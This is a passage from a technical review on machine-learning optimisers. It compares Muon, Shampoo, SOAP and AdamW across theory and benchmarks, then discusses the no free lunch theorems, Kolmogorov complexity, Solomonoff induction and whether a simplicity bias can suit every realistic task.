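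Pedregosa and Scieur (2020), in *Average-Case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation*, turned this kind of knowledge into a general method. Classical theory designs an algorithm for the worst quadratic within a given range of curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Pedregosa and Scieur instead assume a distribution of eigenvalues and derive the algorithm that does best on average over random quadratics with that distribution. They work out the algorithms for the uniform, exponential and Marchenko–Pastur distributions, the last of which describes the covariance eigenvalues of purely random data.

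Each resulting update uses only the current gradient and the two previous positions. Unlike the classical momentum methods, none requires the smallest curvature as an input. They beat the classical methods in some regimes on quadratic and logistic regression problems. The best algorithm still depends on the problems, but only on how their curvatures are distributed, which is much easier to know in advance than the directions of those curvatures.

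### What theory proves about Muon's speed

*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that simplified Muon, like Newton's method, can converge at a rate that doesn't depend on the condition number. The first problem it studies is to find a matrix U such that UUᵀ equals a given matrix. The condition number κ is the ratio of the given matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

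Simplified Muon takes steps of fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, so the learning rate has to shrink by a constant factor at each step. If it halves each time and U is at least as wide as it is tall, about 37 steps reduce the error to a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue for any κ, whereas GD needs a number of steps proportional to κ. Ma and colleagues also studied sign descent, a stand-in for Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount. They found a matrix and a starting point for which sign descent needs at least (κ − 1)/4 steps to reach a very low loss, or about 2,500 when κ is 10,000.

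The second problem is a simplified transformer that must infer a rule from examples in its input. Muon's speed again does not depend on the condition number, while the number of steps grows at least as √κ for GD and as κ for sign descent. The lower bounds for sign descent apply to the worst case, and both problems are much simpler than training a real network.

In *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, Du and Su (2026) derive Muon as an approximate Newton step that ignores how much a layer's inputs vary in different directions. They found that real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so they corrected for this before applying Muon's usual step. On a standard speed test for a small language model, the corrected version needed 6% fewer steps and 4% less time than Muon.

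Whether Muon beats sign descent depends on the data. *Phases of MUON* (Paquette, Marshall et al., 2026) analyses a linear model whose parameters form a matrix. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the two methods converge at the same rate to within a factor of two when each uses its best learning rate. If the inputs vary unequally and the batch is large, Muon learns each direction at a rate proportional to the square root of its variance. It then learns a direction with a hundredth of the variance about 10 times more slowly than the others, whereas gradient descent learns it 100 times more slowly. Sign descent gets this benefit only when the directions line up with individual parameters.

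Paquette and colleagues then let the variance of the kth direction fall as k^(−α) and the initial error in it as k^(−ς), and compared the time each method needs to reach a target loss:

| α | ς | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | Sign descent for a loose target, a tie for a strict one |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Sign descent |
| 1 to 2 | Below 2α − 1 | Sign descent for a loose target, Muon for a strict one |
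| 1 to 2 | Above 2α − 1 | Sign descent |
| Above 2 | Below α + 1 | Muon |
| Above 2 | Above α + 1 | A tie |

Muon trains faster when the variances fall steeply and much of the error lies in the weak directions. Elsewhere it can be much slower. With α = 1.5, ς = 3 and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, for example, sign descent needs only 42% of Muon's time. So an optimiser that computes its preconditioner during training can still suit some data better than others, although here the fit depends on two broad statistics rather than a particular set of directions.

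### Gradient noise can reverse a ranking

The noise in small-batch gradients can remove a preconditioner's advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* that if the noise is equally strong in all directions and much stronger than the signal, Muon's average step is a multiple of the true gradient, so SGD with a suitable learning rate takes the same average step.

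Taking the sign of a gradient discards its size, so 0.1 and 0.01 both become 1. If we first add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average sign is about 0.08 for 0.1 and 0.008 for 0.01, so it is again roughly proportional to the gradient.

Chen and colleagues show that Muon regains some of its benefit when the noise comes from sampling, which has more structure. Suppose a model has to learn two facts, one of which appears in 99% of examples and the other in 1%. Simplified Muon learns both at the same rate if each batch has at least 69 examples, the size at which half of all batches contain the rare fact. With 10 examples per batch, it learns the common fact roughly nine times as fast as the rare one.

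Noise can even make GD better than Newton's method. Start the valley ½(100a² + b²) at a = b = 1, where the loss is 50.5, and let each example add noise of variance 10 to both entries of the gradient. After one step at the learning rate that suits each method best, the expected loss is:

| Batch size | GD | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Newton's method takes long steps along b because the loss curves gently there, so noise in that entry of the gradient moves b a long way. GD hardly moves b, which helps when the gradient along b is mostly noise. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) proved that the same reversal can occur over longer training, even when each method uses its best learning rate and momentum.

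They also tested whether this picture of steep and gentle directions applies to a real language model. Partway through training, they made the batch 16 times larger, which left the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They then used small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. Over the next 8% of training, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap, while using small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

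### Does the advantage grow with the size of the model?

An optimiser's advantage might grow as models get larger. Test loss usually falls as a power of model size N, in proportion to N^(−x), and forecasts of what larger models will achieve depend on the exponent x. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated a model with one layer of fixed random units and a trainable output layer, with between 25 and 5,000 units. The variance of the inputs in the ith direction was i^(−(1+s)), so a larger s means a steeper spectrum. Ramani and Jain put natural language at about s = 1. They ran each combination with ten random seeds and measured these exponents:

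| Method | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Diagonal (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Inverse square root (stand-in for Muon) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Full inverse (natural gradient) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

At s = 1, doubling the model cuts the loss by about 8% with GD and by about 19% with the stand-in for Muon. The gap between GD and the full inverse grows from 0.06 at the flattest spectrum to 0.21 at s = 1.5, then narrows slightly.

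Ramani and Jain's set-up suggests that this is only a difference in speed, although they argue that it is more. They computed both strong preconditioners from the training data, and in a linear problem such a preconditioner leads to essentially the same solution as GD if training runs to the end. They stopped GD after 2,000 steps but computed the full-inverse solution directly. The gap in the exponents therefore probably reflects how much GD had left to learn, which grows when more of the signal lies in weak directions. The gap can still matter in practice, since nobody trains a large language model to the end either. But the result may not carry over to networks that learn their own features, as Ramani and Jain acknowledge.

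### Comparisons across different kinds of task

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the broadest controlled test of training speed. It measures how long an algorithm takes, on fixed hardware, to reach a target validation score on each of several workloads. A workload is a dataset, a model and a target score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries and took about 4,000 training runs.

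Much of the work went into controlling tuning. Hyperparameters are settings the user chooses, such as the learning rate, and a new optimiser can look good because its inventor tuned it more carefully than the optimisers it is compared with. In the main track, entrants had to specify one range of hyperparameters for all workloads. The organisers drew five combinations of values from that range and kept the fastest result. They did this five times and took the median.

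Distributed Shampoo, which uses full matrices instead of a diagonal, won. The baseline was NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum. The table gives times as a share of the time allowed:

| Workload | NAdamW baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | Distributed Shampoo, 0.65 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | CASPR Adaptive and Schedule-Free AdamW, 0.13 |
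| Classifying images, ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | Generalized Adam, 0.97 |
| Classifying images, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | Distributed Shampoo, 0.43 |
| Recognising speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | Amos, 0.71 |
| Recognising speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | Amos, 0.57 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | CASPR Adaptive, 0.12 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | Schedule-Free AdamW, 0.33 |

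Distributed Shampoo was faster than the baseline on all seven workloads that both completed, and 28% faster on average over the eight. A better general-purpose preconditioner can therefore speed up training on some realistic tasks without slowing it on others. But Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two workloads and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation, and no entry reached every target.

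*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries on nine workloads under a stricter rule, which required each entry to use the same configuration on every workload, except for batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages its parameters over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, came first. AdEMAMix came second, but its settings made it equivalent to AdamW. Muon came sixth.

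| Workload | Schedule-Free AdamW | AdamW equivalent | Muon | Fastest of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on adverts | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| MRI scans | 0.27 | 0.37 | Missed | 0.27 |
| Language model | Missed | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | Missed | None |
| Images, vision transformer | Missed | Missed | Missed | 0.75 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.85 | 0.75 | Missed | 0.75 |
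| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.76 | Missed | Missed | 0.73 |
| Molecules | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Translation | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Muon was the fastest entry on adverts and molecules, but it missed five of the nine targets, many of them narrowly. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. A second Muon entry, with different settings and slower code, reached the targets for MRI scans and the vision transformer but missed those for adverts, molecules and translation.

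Kasimbeg and colleagues then tried 100 configurations of several optimisers on every workload, and scored each by the time allowed divided by the time taken (with an estimate for runs that had not quite reached the target). With the best configuration for each workload, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With the best single configuration for all workloads, Muon averaged 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Muon was therefore faster on average only when it was tuned for each workload. The no free lunch theorem does not cover this reversal, because it does not account for tuning effort or running time.

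### Comparisons on language models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many optimisers that supposedly train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute much of the claimed speedup to weak baselines. In a popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. They therefore tuned 11 optimisers separately for each setting, improving one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. For their largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the hyperparameters from smaller models.

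Wen and colleagues found that, after tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the number of tokens (pieces of text) needed to reach a given loss. The fastest ones all multiply the gradient by matrices, including Muon, Kron and SOAP, which runs an Adam-like update in the coordinates given by Shampoo's preconditioner. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Muon was best when training was short relative to the model's size, but SOAP and Kron overtook it when the models were trained on eight times as much text.

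Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and reached a different ranking. The best optimisers on a model with 720 million parameters were AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which also reduces gradient noise. Neither uses a matrix preconditioner. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, where noise matters more, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The two groups also chose different learning rates for larger models.

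To test the effect of batch size, Dang and colleagues retuned five optimisers at each size on the same 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP was third. Muon beat Shampoo at 512,000 and lost to it at 2 million. These three differ by at most about 0.02 nats in loss (2% in perplexity), so the changes in their ranking matter less to a user than the choice between this group and AdamW.

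Measuring time instead of data can also change the winner. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon and AdamW on four small workloads. They tried 23 configurations of each method on each workload, then ran the best one with five new random seeds. The table shows how much lower Muon's loss was than AdamW's, with negative numbers where AdamW did better:

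| Workload | Test loss, equal data | Average validation loss, equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 17.7 million parameters | 4.8% | −7.0% |
| Language model, 33.6 million parameters | 7.0% | −3.4% |
| Images, balanced classes | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Images, very unequal classes | 26.0% | 22.3% |

With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. But it processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, because it spent more than half its time computing the update. The gain per example made up for the slower speed on images but not on text. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation on one graphics processor and warn against applying their timings to larger models, where the update takes a smaller share of each step. Wen and colleagues estimate that a good implementation adds less than 10% to the time per step.

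The same trade-off appears in diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* reports that Muon and SOAP ended with a loss 18% lower than AdamW's, but each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. Their lead was smaller when all three had the same running time.

It is still unclear whether the gains shrink as models grow. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, link the shrinkage to weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step. When they instead fixed the size of each weight matrix and of its updates, Muon needed 20% to 30% fewer training tokens on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Ramani and Jain also cite Chen and others (2025), who kept an advantage of about 1.4 times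 up to 1.4 billion parameters by carefully adjusting the hyperparameters as the model grew. At much larger scale, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimisers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Both stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW got worse.

Matrix preconditioners thus beat AdamW on most workloads when each method is well tuned and they are compared by how much data they need. No one preconditioner is best on most workloads, and AdamW and its relatives remain ahead when the user cannot tune, when batches are small and noisy, or when a slow implementation cancels the gain.

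### What leading models use

Leading open models have moved quickly to Muon. Wen and colleagues described Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon, as a notable exception among the large models of 2025. By October 2026, Chen and colleagues cited DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 as users of Muon, and Dragutinović and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat, a small open project. Whether commercial models with unpublished training recipes also use it is a matter of speculation.

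Adoption is weak evidence about which optimiser is best, because developers copy one another and can rarely afford to train a large model twice. It shows that one method can work well enough to become a default for many models, but these models all do the same kind of task, with similar architectures and very large batches. Even in these models, Muon leaves the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors) and some other parameters to AdamW, and these can make up most of the network. In Akhtar and colleagues' Muon runs, AdamW updated 73% of the parameters in the smaller language model and 58% in the larger one.

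## Can one fixed bias do well on every realistic task?

Muon's success with large language models is weak evidence about very different tasks, but several researchers argue that one bias could work well on almost every task people care about. They note that the no free lunch theorem for supervised learning averages over all possible labellings, almost all of which have no pattern. If real tasks come from the few that have structure, a learner that prefers simple explanations could do well on all of them and do poorly only on tasks that nobody encounters. To assess this argument, we need a definition of simplicity that stays the same across tasks.

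### Short programs and the universal distribution

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a million 1s, which the phrase "one million ones" describes completely. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The definition also applies to labellings and cost functions, because listing their values in a fixed order gives a string.

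Most strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, so at most one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

The universal distribution replaces the flat average with one that favours short programs. It gives a function f the probability

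m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 points. Under a uniform distribution, each has probability 2^−1000. Suppose that the function equal to 0 everywhere has a 20-bit program. Its universal probability is then about 2^−20, or one in a million, while a typical patternless function still gets roughly 2^−1000.

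Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, describe an equivalent way to draw a function, up to a constant factor. A computer runs random coin flips as its program, and the function it prints is the one drawn. The flips match a particular 20-bit program about one time in a million. Any rule that a short program can express, such as a straight line, a repeating block or the digits of π, is therefore relatively likely to be drawn.

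No program can compute K for every string. But the size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit on K for the original file.

### Do real data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…*, argue that real-world data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity, and that this explains why a few architectures now handle so many kinds of data. Using the standard tool bzip2, they compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.4 gigabytes. After random shuffling, the same data compressed to only 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so some of the saving came from the order of the data and not just from an inefficient file format.

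Labels can be compressible too. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a standard coding method can store that label in log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. At that rate, the labels for 100,000 examples with two equally common classes need about 15,000 bits instead of 100,000, plus the bits that describe the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues used small neural networks as classifiers and compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, as well as those of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets.

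They also proved a converse. With a million random two-way labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe will almost never have a training loss more than about 1% below that of guessing (ignoring a small constant). The same argument applies to any classifier whose description is much shorter than the list of labels.

In their most striking experiment, they trained image networks on tables of data about subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays. They turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network to predict the label. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with one another, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were useless. It still predicted well. To explain why, Goldblum and colleagues used a bound on the error on new data, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

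test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of a self-delimiting description of the trained network, and n is the number of examples. For a 5,000-bit network and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.19 with 50,000 examples and 0.06 with 500,000. The bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance, although nobody had adjusted them to the subject of each table.

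However, the networks had short descriptions partly by design, because Goldblum and colleagues trained them within a random subspace of at most 2,000 dimensions and then rounded the parameters. The experiment shows that a network built for images can represent simple solutions to unrelated problems and that training can find them, but not that ordinary training tends to find them or that a method designed for tables would do no better.

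Goldblum and colleagues then tested language models on number sequences generated from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

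GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters. This time the complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 1, 0, 1, … has complexity 2. On sequences of 10 bits, the untrained models strongly favoured the simple ones. On sequences of 100 bits, the effect was tiny:

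| Source of 100,000 sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random bits | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With so many samples, the difference of 0.36 is highly statistically significant, but it is less than 1% of the difference between the trained models and random bits. On this measure, almost all of the preference came from the data.

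Other untrained networks have a more substantial bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew random parameters for fully connected networks and recorded which true-or-false function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is the function's complexity as estimated by a common compression method. The pattern hardly changed when they drew the parameters from a different distribution.

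### One learner for small and large data sets

People commonly choose a small model when they have few examples and a flexible one when they have many. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions can do both jobs. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with one of two large vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The combined prediction was a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, and a penalty discouraged weight on the larger one. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, and on ImageNet, which has more than a million:

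| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-B | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin-B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combinations nearly match the better network in each column, except that GoogLeNet with ViT-B/16 loses three points on CIFAR-100. But Goldblum and colleagues combined networks that were already trained, and learned only a single weight. This is closer to choosing automatically between two specialised networks than to having one bias that suits both situations.

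Automatic choice needs little data even with far more candidates than the 20 preconditioners considered earlier. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples. Replacing K ln 2 with ln(100 million) in the bound above shows that, with 99% probability, the winner's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points above its validation error. (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4.) This guarantee comes from the validation data and would hold for complicated models too.

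A short description is also only part of what makes a task easy for a network. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation for each piece of input, so it cannot carry out many short programs that take a long time to run. Goldblum and colleagues cite findings that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure. A model can do more computation if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

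### How much of the bias comes from the architecture?

Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of a network's ability to generalise to its architecture and little to the optimiser. They cite experiments in which networks generalised well after training without random batches, or without gradients at all. The usual explanation is that many more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, so a random setting that fits the data is likely to compute something simple. The volume hypothesis is the idea that good solutions fill most of the space of settings that fit the data, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats it as a consequence of this bias towards simplicity.

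Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this explanation into a theorem. They studied an imaginary learner that picks parameters uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. It has no optimiser and no preference for small or simple parameters. Suppose that a small network with w units per layer and d layers can reproduce the true function, and the learner uses a larger network with W units per layer and D layers. Madhow and Wang proved that the learner's error rate on n examples is at most about

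wdWD / n

apart from constants and logarithms. The large network has roughly W²D parameters, so when w and d are small the bound is much lower than a count of parameters would suggest.

For example, with W = 1,000 and w = 10, the large network can copy the small one by using ten units per layer and ignoring the rest. Only the weights leading into those ten units, about 10,000 of the million in each layer, need particular values. The others can take almost any value, so the copies fill an enormous volume of weight space. A function that needs all 1,000 units leaves far fewer weights free to vary, so randomly chosen weights rarely produce it.

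Madhow and Wang extended the result to data with some labels altered by an adversary. If the share of altered labels is ε and each layer has W units, the error can be as large as about Wε. With 1,000 units per layer, the bound is therefore useful only when far fewer than one label in a thousand is altered. Running this learner on a large network is also infeasible. The theorem shows that an architecture can supply a useful bias by itself, but it does not show that networks trained with Adam or Muon behave like random choices.

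There is also good evidence that the optimiser matters. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and others, who found that SGD's early progress amounts to learning a linear classifier and that it learns more complex functions later. In the routing task by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD found the shared rule, while simplified Muon memorised the training pairs. Both optimisers used the same architecture and data, so the volume of the solutions cannot explain the difference.

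These findings can be reconciled. The architecture makes some functions much easier to reach than others, and if most of the easy functions that fit the data agree on new inputs, the choice among reasonable optimisers matters little. If they disagree, as in tasks with two competing clues, the result depends on the optimiser. This would explain why Ruan and colleagues found differences of a few percentage points on ordinary image tests, while Yoshida and Nitanda found differences of up to 52 points on altered digits.

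Even a bias that comes from the architecture doesn't suit every realistic task. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, tend to learn simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports tasks on which a different bias works better. Adjusting the bias by learning a new activation function for each data set improved results on those tasks.

### Why simplicity helps prediction more than search

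Under the universal distribution, search algorithms no longer tie. Everitt and colleagues proved this with functions that equal 1 at one point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. A program that puts the needle at the first point has the same short length however large the search space X is. To put it at some other position, the program must specify where the needle is, which takes about log₂|X| bits. In a large enough space, the two functions therefore have different probabilities although they are shuffles of each other, which breaks Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie. Everitt and colleagues also showed that some algorithms find the highest value in fewer evaluations on average than others.

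But this advantage is limited. For any algorithm that a computer can run, a short program can simulate it on every possible function and print the one on which it does worst. The program's length depends on the algorithm but not on the size of the search space, so the probability of the worst function stays above some fixed positive value as the space grows. On that function, the algorithm visits every point before it finds the maximum. Its average number of evaluations must therefore grow in proportion to |X|, as it does for random search.

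The needle functions lead to a similar limit even for algorithms that no computer could run. Together, these functions have at least a fixed share of the universal distribution's probability, however large the search space is. Every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a needle that is equally likely to be at any point. If the needle functions' share is a thousandth, the average over the whole distribution is at least 500 evaluations in a space of a million points and 500,000 in a space of a billion.

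Everitt and colleagues conclude that no computable algorithm can do much better than random search, but their theorems rule out only an advantage that keeps growing with the size of the search space. A large advantage is still possible in practice. For an algorithm whose description takes 100 bits, the proven minimum share of points it must visit could be as small as 2^−100, which is no obstacle in any search space that people use. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading too much into the negative results.

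Needle functions are easy to predict. A learner that has seen only 0s will predict 0 everywhere, and on a million points it makes one mistake. But a search algorithm needs to find the point that the learner gets wrong. It must also choose at each step between points that would reveal more about the function and points likely to have a good value, whereas a learner receives its examples whatever it predicts.

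Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), and programs that predict well gain weight. If the loss on each bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to the correct bit, the total loss exceeds that of any L-bit program by at most L. So if a 100-bit program predicts a million-bit sequence perfectly, Solomonoff induction has a total loss of at most 100 on that sequence, compared with a million for random guessing.

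Lattimore and Hutter looked for a similar advantage in classification, where the learner must label all the remaining inputs without further feedback. They first proved that, under the universal distribution, some algorithm does better than guessing. It predicts 1 for every new input if all the training labels are 1, because the constant function is then much more likely than any alternative. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be very small.

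They obtained a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the training labels. If f is the true function and the inputs themselves are simple to list, its share of errors on new inputs is at most about

2K(f) / (number of labelled inputs)

plus an allowance for constants. For a 100-bit function and 10,000 randomly chosen labelled inputs out of a million, the formula gives 2%, and the constants could add up to about 10 percentage points. The bound holds for every simple function, so the learner doesn't need to know what kind of structure to expect.

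A learner that prefers simple explanations does need varied examples, and it can fail completely on a very simple task because of how someone chose the data. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the 16 strings of four bits, where the label is the first bit. If the learner sees the labels of the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, all of them are 0. The simplest explanation is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight other strings. If a coin toss decides which labels the learner sees, it will probably find the right rule.

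### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program that produces some data depends on the programming language. For two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between them, which is the same for all data. A translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it is ten times as long as the binary labels of 1,000 examples, so changing the language can turn the most complex labelling into the simplest.

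Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, takes this objection further. Any probability distribution corresponds to some coding scheme in which more likely things have shorter codes, so any learner has a "simplicity" bias in some language. He adds that, for any prediction method a computer can run, we can choose a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out none of these methods until someone justifies a particular language.

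One reply is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this holds for the ideal version of Solomonoff prediction, which no computer can run, but that computable approximations need not converge. Defenders therefore cannot appeal to both convergence and practical approximations.

Sterkenburg traces a further weakness of the approximations to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, although a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own can generate it, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Thus, even if all real tasks come from short programs, no learner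 that we can run is guaranteed to succeed on all of them.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept much of this criticism and give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They illustrate the problem with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where counting starts again at 0 after 18. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, and so f(0) = 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations and gives f(0) = 9. Each function belongs to a family of 361 candidates that differ only in their last two coefficients, so the size of the family is no reason to prefer one function to the other.

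They propose favouring functions that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them given everything the learner already has. An AI system with an internet connection can use a short command to download a programming language or a trained model, then use it to help make a prediction. The choice of language matters less because the system can download any language in use.

They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most a constant plus the number of bits of information the predictor's code contains about the data beyond what the learner could already access. A program containing next year's sports results would beat it, but nobody has such a program. The theorem guarantees that no realistic rival would do much better, but not that the predictions will be accurate. It also assumes unlimited computing time, so it sets a standard for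 practical learners without showing how close any of them comes.

### Can experience justify the preference?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that the assumption behind the no free lunch theorems "seems absurd" in real-world situations, because people do learn. Goldblum and colleagues also rely on experience, showing that common data sets are compressible. But people often collect data because they expect to find a pattern, so these data sets may be simpler than the tasks future users will bring.

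Ebtekar and colleagues object that any argument from past success is itself inductive. They prove a version of the theorem for learning how to learn. Even after someone has completely solved a series of problems, every possible next problem occurs equally often among all possible series that begin the same way. Past problems therefore provide no evidence about the next one unless we assume some connection between them.

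The same limit applies to evolution. In their example, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns the same number. After three days, every survivor has answered correctly three times. If the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 answers correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that in nature, molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones, so the first population would already have favoured simple functions. This explains how living things could have acquired a useful bias, but it is still an assumption that the bias will help on future tasks.

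Wolpert argues that work like Lattimore and Hutter's doesn't refute the no free lunch theorems, because it "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and then finds that some algorithms do better under it. Lattimore and Hutter agree that they are assuming a bias, but defend it as universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an assumption this broad still needs a defence. The assumption's dependence on the choice of language suggests that it does.

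Sterkenburg recommends asking which data a particular network's bias does and doesn't suit, instead of appealing to a universal standard. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that the model-relative defence of standard learning methods also provides a qualified justification for preferring simplicity.

### Biases learned from many tasks

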